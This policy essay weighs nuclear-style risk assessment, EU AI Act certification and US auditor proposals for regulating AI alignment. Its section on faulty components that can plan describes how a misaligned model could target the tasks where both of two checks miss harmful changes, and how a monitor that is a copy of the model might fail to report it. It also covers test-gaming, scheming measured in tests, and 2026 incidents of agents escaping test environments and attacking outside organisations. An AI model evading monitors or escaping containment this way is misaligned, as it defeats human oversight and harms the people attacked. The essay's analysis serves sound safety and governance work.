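In one accident sequence, with invented numbers, a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. Its core then needs cooling from either of two identical emergency pumps, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time. This sequence therefore damages the core 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 times a year, or once in 200,000 years.

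Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood in the room they share or a mistake the same technician made on each. Shared causes then disable both pumps 0.001 of the time. Each pump fails from other causes 0.009 of the time, so both fail by coincidence 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. In total, both pumps fail 0.001081 of the time, and core damage happens about once in 18,500 years. That is almost 11 times as often as before, even though each pump is just as reliable.

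| Emergency cooling | Chance that all pumps fail when needed | Core damage from this sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pumps, independent failures | 0.0001 | once in 200,000 years |
| Two identical pumps, a tenth of failures shared | 0.001081 | once in 18,500 years |
| Three identical pumps, same shared cause | 0.001001 | once in 20,000 years |
| Two identical pumps and one of a different kind | 0.0000108 | once in 1.85 million years |

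A third identical pump barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Adding a different kind of pump that also fails 1 time in 100, but for unrelated reasons, makes it 100 times less likely that every pump fails at once.

In some of the worst moments in nuclear history, a shared cause disabled several safety systems at once. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The cables served several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima was another shared cause.

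The totals these assessments produce are uncertain. A committee under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the *Reactor Safety Study* had greatly understated its margins of error, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had singled out small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. It identified weaknesses better than it estimated how often they would cause an accident, and this is still broadly true of the method.

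### How small a chance is acceptable

In 1986 the NRC published safety goals, which state how much risk it thinks the public should bear. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. An American's yearly risk of accidental death is roughly 5 in 10,000, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. A parallel goal limits cancer deaths caused by the plant to 0.1 per cent of cancer deaths from all other causes.

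Checking a plant against these goals means predicting where the wind will carry the radiation and how quickly people will leave. The NRC therefore also uses a simpler benchmark, endorsed in 1990, that a reactor should suffer core damage less than about once in 10,000 years of operation. A hundred reactors that just met it would average one such accident a century. In the example above, the shared-cause sequence alone uses up more than half of that allowance.

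The goals guide the NRC's rule-making, and a plant does not lose its licence merely because an estimate exceeds them. They also separate the political choice of a limit from the engineering question of whether a particular plant stays below it. The answer to the engineering question shouldn't depend on how much anyone wants the electricity.

### Why regulators ask for a different kind of backup

Engineers can measure how quickly pumps wear out from thousands of similar pumps, but software does not wear out. A mistake in a program has no effect until a particular input arrives, and the program then fails every time it receives that input. The chance of failure therefore depends on how often that input comes up, which may be unknown, and the failure rates that matter in a nuclear plant are too low to establish by testing alone. If a plant runs the same program on four computers, all four may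 receive the same input and fail together.

Regulators deal with this by assuming that the software might fail and asking what else would protect the plant. Since 1993 the NRC has expected applicants with digital protection systems to analyse a shared software fault and, where necessary, to provide a different means of doing the same job. In 2023 it began to allow other solutions if a risk assessment supports them. Sizewell B, a British plant that opened in 1995, has a computerised protection system and a second one that uses magnetic circuits and no software.

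Writing a second program for the same job adds less protection than it seems to. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions were individually very reliable, but across a million test cases they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different people had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

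### The safety case

British regulators expect a nuclear plant's operator to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The government extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988.

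*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice to make a biological weapon. The evidence might be that the model failed a set of laboratory-planning questions. The argument linking the two would be that the questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them would also fail at the task. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part, which in this case is probably the assumption that the model was trying to answer the questions correctly.

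The British regime also accepts that some risk will remain. The operator must reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues point out that this standard is awkward to apply when the possible harm is the end of humanity. If the severity is in effect infinite, even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk, and almost no precaution would be too expensive.

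Several AI companies have adopted the idea of safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and in 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that most of this work uses the term but omits much of the method.

Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for the moment of release, as an argument that tests on the finished model found nothing too dangerous. Safety engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. An AI safety case written this way would record, for instance, why the developer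 removed certain material from the training data and what it did when a training method seemed to encourage deception.

They also found faults in how AI researchers build the arguments. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but omits the reasoning that should connect the two. An influential early paper recommended that regulators also read a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, an idea Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected. Other researchers suggested that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite is more plausible, since a powerful and opaque system depends more on the people running it.

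A safety case can miss serious hazards when the people preparing it treat it as paperwork. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed it. An AI developer that starts writing its safety case after the model is finished, with a launch date approaching, will be similarly tempted to assume that the model is safe.

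Lee and colleagues make a different criticism, that traditional safety cases depend on stable designs and known ways of failing, which AI systems lack. Developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may find that the supplier has changed the model without notice. The two criticisms are compatible. A regulator would learn much more from a record of decisions made during training than from release tests. But an engine designer can explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, while nobody yet knows which training decisions make a model aligned.

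### What the supporters want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI developers to show, as nuclear operators do, that the chance of disaster is below a set limit. In interviews he has suggested a ceiling of about one in 100 million a year for human extinction. Developers may reply that they don't understand their systems well enough to calculate the risk. Russell says that if so, they shouldn't have permission to release them.

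Under reactor-style licensing, the regulator sets a safety limit and leaves the developer to find a design that meets it, so the rule can still apply if the technology changes. Making the limit public also makes it harder for the regulator to approve a model just because its developer is important or a competitor is about to launch.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) are more cautious in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They compare risk thresholds with the capability thresholds that companies mostly use. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm. For example, a model must not add more than a certain amount to the yearly chance of a cyberattack above a certain cost. A capability threshold triggers precautions once a model can do some dangerous thing. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because the harm is what people care about, but much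 harder to check. For now, they advise choosing acceptable levels of risk, using those to set the capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on capability. They think governments should eventually set the risk limits.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have tried to supply the missing estimates in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. In their method, assessors work through a list of a system's aspects, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then rate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating. A report card combines the results.

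This would be better than choosing a few tests without giving reasons. An outsider could see that the developer had thought of a danger, judged it unlikely, and relied on a particular assumption. But in most of the bands the number would come from expert judgement, whereas a reactor analyst can look up how often a certain type of valve sticks. Multiplying several guesses also multiplies their errors. If an assessor's probability for each of four steps could be wrong by a factor of 10, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

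*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a simpler nuclear tool, the hazard category. The US Department of Energy sorts its own nuclear facilities by the harm they could do if nothing contained their radioactive material. The lowest category covers harm close to the source, the next covers harm across the site, and the highest covers harm beyond it. Operators have to do more to prove that facilities in the higher categories are safe. A regulator could sort AI systems in a similar way, by what they could do and what they could reach, without estimating probabilities. The regulator would use a system's category to decide how much evidence of alignment to demand, but the category would not itself be evidence of alignment.

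### The reactor test applied to a trained model

If a developer asked for a licence on the ground that its model was aligned, the regulator could require the kind of analysis it would expect from a reactor company. That analysis would need an understanding of how the system works, a list of the ways it can fail, and data on how often its parts fail.

Reactor engineers can use physics to calculate how much heat the fuel will give off an hour after shutdown and how fast the water will boil away, even for a plant that nobody has built. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave. Researchers can identify some of the concepts that a model represents internally and have changed its behaviour by altering them. This is real progress, but it doesn't yet allow anyone to predict how a model will behave in a new situation.

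Researchers have a partial list of failures, including models that learn the wrong goal, exploit mistakes in their reward, or behave well only while someone is watching. Nobody can say that the list is complete, which matters because the method assigns zero probability to any path to failure that nobody thought of. The chip company NVIDIA keeps a catalogue of AI hazards that draws on incident databases and other sources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces a passage in which the company describes the catalogue as suitable for a model with well-defined capabilities and a known use, but a general-purpose frontier model has neither.

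The data are the weakest part of the case. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and their operators have recorded how pumps, valves and generators behaved. A neural network has no separate parts with their own failure rates, though developers do measure how often models misbehave in tests. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that cut scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. An analyst could not use that figure in a calculation like a pump's failure rate, because it is another surrogate measure from staged situations.

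The equipment around the model is easier to assess. Access controls, logs, network barriers and off switches are conventional engineering, and companies have long experience of how they fail. So a reactor-style assessment would work best on containment and worst on the model, and it would naturally end in a finding about risk rather than alignment. The NRC similarly licenses a plant at a site, with its walls, pumps and operators, and makes no separate ruling that the core is trustworthy. Even the worked example in Feakins and colleagues' paper, which includes deceptive alignment as one of its two hazards, is meant to show that the system doesn't lead to catastrophe.

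### When the faulty component can plan

A flood made the two-pump system in the example almost 11 times more dangerous. A misaligned model could be worse, because it might deliberately look for a way to disable redundant safeguards at the same time.

Suppose a company uses a model to write code and checks the work with an automated monitor and a human reviewer, each of which misses 1 per cent of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful change in 10,000 gets past both. If the model does a million tasks a year, there are about 100 on which both checks would miss a harmful change. A model that made harmful changes at random would nearly always be caught early. But if it could recognise those 100 tasks and made harmful changes only on them, it would succeed every time, even though the measured reliability of the two checks would be the same.

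The checks may also share a weakness with the model. If the monitor is another copy of the model, it also has whatever made the first copy misbehave, so it might recognise the harmful change and not report it. A monitor from a different developer would be better, just as a different kind of pump is. It is uncertain how much better, because companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, and the 27 student programs failed together even though they had much less in common.

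Nuclear regulators do not use probabilities for this sort of problem. The NRC's 1986 safety goals left out sabotage because the agency saw no basis for measuring the risk. Its security rules instead describe the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons, skills and any insider help, and the agency stages mock assaults to test the guards. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security have traditionally been separate disciplines, and they are wary of mixing the two. Misalignment doesn't fit comfortably into either, since the attacker would be the AI system being licensed.

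AI researchers have their own version of the mock assault. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had one team design safeguards for a coding model while another worked out how the model could slip hidden flaws past them. The safeguards passed if they withstood the best attack the second team could devise. A regulator could ask for this test before granting a licence, and would learn more from it than from multiplying miss rates, provided the attacking team was at least as resourceful as the model. The exercise starts from the assumption that the model is misaligned, so a good result is a reason to trust the safeguards but is not evidence about the model's aims.

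## The case for certification against technical standards: the EU AI Act

No government official examines most toys, lifts and medical devices before they go on sale in the European Union. The law sets general requirements for a product, and standards bodies work out the engineering detail. The maker checks its product against the standards, sometimes with an outside assessor, and then puts the CE mark on it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this method to many AI systems, but puts frontier models under separate rules that involve no certificate.

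### How a product gets the CE mark

EU law requires protective equipment to absorb the shock of an impact but doesn't specify how much. For bicycle helmets, the European standard EN 1078 sets the limit. A tester drops a helmet containing a metal head onto an anvil at about 20 kilometres an hour, and the head must not decelerate at more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity. A notified body, a private assessor authorised by a government, examines a sample helmet, and the maker declares that the rest match it.

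The general rule about shock is an "essential requirement". EN 1078 is a harmonised standard, meaning that the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. A maker that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities must accept that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Makers can ignore the standard, but then they have to prove compliance another way.

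The AI Act uses this approach for "high-risk" AI, which it mostly defines by use, such as sorting job applications or assessing credit. Articles 9 to 15 set the essential requirements, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. No article requires the AI to be aligned. Under Article 9, the developer must reduce the risks until it judges the remaining risks acceptable.

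Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity to developers that follow harmonised standards. If the standards bodies refuse to write a standard, miss the deadline or produce an inadequate standard, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

Article 43 sets out who checks the system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the original wording. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the part on regulated products.

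| High-risk system | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose developer has fully applied the harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometric system whose developer has not fully applied the standards, or for which none exist | A notified body |
| AI used in infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration or the courts | The developer |
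| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

A developer that checks its own AI system follows Annex VI. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the essential requirements, and verifies that it designed and monitors the AI system as the documentation describes.

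Under Annex VII, an outside assessor, called a notified body, reviews the developer's quality management system and documentation, and can inspect the training and test data. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable methods have failed. If a system fails because of its training data, the developer must retrain it before reapplying. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the developer periodically.

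The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which can be digital under Article 48. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. A CE mark without a number is therefore only the developer's own statement that its system complies.

The Digital Omnibus adds one case in which a public body would examine the system. If the same company or group builds both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, and that system needs outside assessment, the Commission is to assess it before it goes on the market. This covers only a few systems, and the Commission would check them against the same essential requirements.

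### Why frontier models need no certificate

Articles 51 to 56 govern general-purpose models, which do not go through this procedure. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model still has to assess the tool under Annex VI.

Article 51 defines a class of models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying together the number of parameters, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and six. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

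Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in the group. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the limit. Computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, so the limit is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but it does not measure whether they are aligned.

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. None of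 these articles requires the developer to get official approval before releasing the model.

Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They call the Code voluntary in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

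The Code treats loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment with human intent among the possible causes, along with deception, resistance to having its goals changed, and the pursuit of power. A developer that signs must study these tendencies as well as the model's capabilities. It must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a description of how it intends the model to behave, which an alignment regulator would also need.

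The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer identifies the risks and estimates their likelihood and severity. If it judges them unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until they are acceptable. Under the Code, developers should define measurable levels of risk in advance, justify them and leave a safety margin, but the Code doesn't set a maximum. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, published their own figure for how much risk people living near a reactor should bear.

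The developer's report is in effect its own finding about its model's risk. It normally sends the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. Officials can disagree with the finding, but by then the public may already be using the model.

### Where the standards stand

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published documents and 35 in preparation, but many are technical reports or other documents that give no presumption of conformity.

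The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard on managing the risks of AI systems, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was less advanced, and national standards bodies were still reviewing the draft in May.

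The Commission first asked for these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. When the work fell behind, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation had gone well, and to leave comments from that consultation for the standard's next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

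The Digital Omnibus cites the late standards as one reason for simplifying the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Notified bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can temporarily assess the AI in them without a separate authorisation under the AI Act, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028.

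The Commission's request concerns the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but frontier developers would still rely on the Code even if JTC 21 finished everything the Commission has requested.

### The Commission's powers and its first cases

The rules for general-purpose models have not been postponed in the same way. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

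The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and parameters, and for the means to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what its examiners do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

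In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law and there is a risk of serious harm. The burden is on the Commission to find a breach, whereas a drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it.

The first cases concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests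 for information. In October Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, said that the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

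Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for trials of a system's intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack outside organisations.

The Commission's better argument is probably that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. How this duty fits with the exclusion is unsettled, and an EU document on IPEX, a database of parliamentary papers, acknowledges a need for guidance on the research exemptions.

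If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap for anyone worried about misalignment, because a developer will often see the first signs of it in an unreleased model, which can do harm from inside the developer's own network. If the Commission is right, it could penalise developers for assessing or containing the risk badly. The Commission still would not have to decide whether their models were aligned, because the Act does not make it an offence to release a misaligned model.

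### What standards do well

Technical standards are easier to change than laws. A legislature can require developers to control the risk of deception, for instance, and leave the choice of tests to specialists. When researchers find a better test, the standards body can adopt it without reopening the political argument about whether to regulate AI. A developer with an even better method can use that instead if it can show that the method meets the legal requirement.

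More people can take part in writing a standard than in a private negotiation between a company and its regulator. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and consult on drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission also reviews each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal, so the standards bodies cannot weaken the law by themselves.

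The EU has strong leverage over companies based elsewhere, because they must follow its rules to sell to its roughly 450 million people. Building one version of a product for the whole world is often cheaper than building a separate one for Europe, so a European safety requirement can improve products sold in other countries. Certification against technical standards also needs relatively few officials, since developers and private assessors do most of the checking.

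The record on AI has been less impressive so far. It took more than three years from the Commission's first request to publish one harmonised standard in the Official Journal, and frontier models changed enormously in that time. The process became less open when the standards bodies tried to catch up. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive it is.

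Later revisions may be quicker than the first editions. Even so, a fast committee can only write down a test that somebody has invented.

### Writing a standard for alignment

EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, works because engineers can measure how sharply a head decelerates and injury research links that measurement to harm. The standard also fixes the drop height and anvil shape, so two laboratories should get similar results. A comparable standard for alignment would need a quantity to measure, a repeatable way to measure it, a pass mark, and evidence that models that pass behave as intended once people use them.

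A committee could standardise the staged situations used for testing and set a maximum rate of lying or rule-breaking. Companies' results would be easier to compare, but models would also be easier to train for the test, and descriptions of it would end up in the training data of later models. Keeping the test questions secret would help, though a model might still recognise the kind of situation.

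A product that can recognise a standard test can behave differently during it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars kept within the limit during a test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU then repaired its standard by adding a test on public roads.

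The repair worked because a portable instrument can measure exhaust gases on any road. An AI company can monitor a model in ordinary use too, but it has no instrument that can detect a hidden goal. The company might also have trained the model in good faith, so there might be no guilty engineer or suspicious code for investigators to find.

Standards could still improve how developers test and contain their models. They could specify how testers report their methods, how hard testers must try to make a model misbehave, which logs a company must keep and who can shut a system down. They could also require several kinds of test, so that a developer couldn't choose the one its model passed. If a model met such a standard, a regulator would know that the developer had tested and contained it competently, and would have better evidence for a risk finding. A regulator that certified the model as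 aligned on this basis would be claiming more than the standard had tested.

### Whether a good process is evidence about the model

EN 18286 sets requirements for an organisation. A company that follows it should know who is responsible for each decision, record its tests and correct the faults it finds. Compliance is some evidence about the company's products, because careful companies catch more faults.

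Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a certain fault, and developers don't release models in which they find it. A careless developer that finds the fault half the time releases 90 models, of which 10 (11 per cent) are faulty. A careful developer that finds it nine times in ten releases 82, of which 2 (about 2.4 per cent) are faulty. So it is useful to know that a model came from the careful developer.

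If the fault doesn't show up in any test that either developer runs, each developer releases all 100 of its models, and 20 per cent of them are faulty. The careful developer has better records, but its models are just as likely to have this fault. A certificate for the process is therefore good evidence that a model lacks the faults the process can detect. If a model behaves well only while someone is watching, the certificate provides very little evidence that it is safe until the process includes a test that can find the problem.

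The breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) are the best-known case of a dangerous product made under a certified process. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, so the implants carried the CE mark. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling many of them with a cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants, and many had them removed. A French court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

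TÜV Rheinland's certificate covered the system PIP said it used to make and check its implants, not the chemical makeup of the gel in each one. The notified body visited the company eight times, always by appointment, without inspecting its business records or testing the implants. PIP's files showed the approved gel, and staff hid evidence of the unapproved gel before the visits.

After a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there were signs that a device might not meet the requirements, a notified body had to take all the steps needed to find out. The EU later made surprise visits compulsory for notified bodies that certify the makers of higher-risk medical devices.

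Annex VII of the AI Act is stricter than the rules PIP exploited, because the assessor must run its own tests when the developer's are unsatisfactory. But it does not specifically require surprise visits, and it does not apply to general-purpose models. The Commission's new powers of access would be more useful against a frontier developer that falsified its records, because officials could compare the documents with the model itself.

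PIP knew what was in its implants and lied about it. The developer of a misaligned model might describe its training accurately and sincerely believe that the model was safe, so a file written in good faith could be as misleading as PIP's. A chemist could have exposed PIP's fraud by analysing the gel from a single implant, but nobody has an equivalent test for a model's parameters.

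## The case for supervised private auditors and a government power to block

Several American proposals would have supervised private firms examine frontier developers, much as the EU uses notified bodies, and would let the government block a model it considers too dangerous.

### How the American proposals changed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Anderljung and colleagues published their paper on licensing and its alternatives that July. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress passed none of these proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the political mood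 turned against regulation, while support grew for a milder rule requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are laws of this kind.

Attitudes to AI risk changed again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says the model's hacking abilities led Trump administration officials to take seriously risks they had spent months dismissing. In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the review he had in mind to drug approval. But Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up voluntary reviews of models by federal agencies.

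Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They reworked its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July.

Over the summer, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during testing, and pressure on Washington grew. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Earlier in September, Trump had called warnings about AI safety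 a "hoax", but on the 29th he signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with the heads of the leading companies.

Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. In the first week of December, the Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Congress had passed no law requiring this.

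### When a voluntary review works like a licence

Officially, a developer can decline the federal review and release its model anyway, but Hashim and colleagues think that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Their claim is plausible because the federal government is a large customer for AI, controls exports and can open investigations. A company that released a model over officials' objections would therefore have reason to expect trouble in its other dealings with the government. Anthropic had already clashed with the administration earlier in 2026.

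An informal licence lacks most of the protections of a formal one, such as a drug company's right to a hearing and an appeal. An AI developer that holds back a model because an official sounded unhappy cannot appeal, since nothing was formally refused, and the public has no written finding to read. Officials can also apply a different test to the next company. An informal licence is also a poor safeguard, because it works only on developers that care what the current administration thinks of them.

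Supporters of the new bills can present them as limits on the government as well as on the companies. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make emergency orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official tried to do so another way.

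### Private auditors under public supervision

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that show they can deliver it. Each AI company must then hire one of these regulators. The American bills call such a firm an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

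Supporters say this suits a technology that changes faster than legislation. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours the FRONTIER Act because it licenses auditors to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, made a similar argument in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

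Private auditors could also try several methods at once, which is useful when nobody knows the best way to test for misalignment. If one firm studies a model's internal workings and another tests the model on long simulated jobs, the regulator can compare their findings. A single government laboratory might settle on one method too early.

Others want private auditors but think the government should write the rules those auditors apply. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Without such standards, private auditors would choose the acceptable level of risk themselves.

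Anthropic's policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, compares its approach with aviation regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes detailed rules for aircraft and lets approved private engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturers, do much of the checking. The FAA keeps the final decision and can ground an aircraft immediately without first asking a judge, as it did by emergency order in March 2019 after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The comparison works well for the division of labour, but aircraft inspectors have a much clearer idea of what to test than AI auditors do.

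OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, turn the main state rules into federal law, and then stop states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint assumes an industry of private assessors that does not yet exist. With only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks government testers might be quicker and more independent. It also notes that the blueprint relies on liability for severe harms to enforce its other duties, but states that liability only as a principle.

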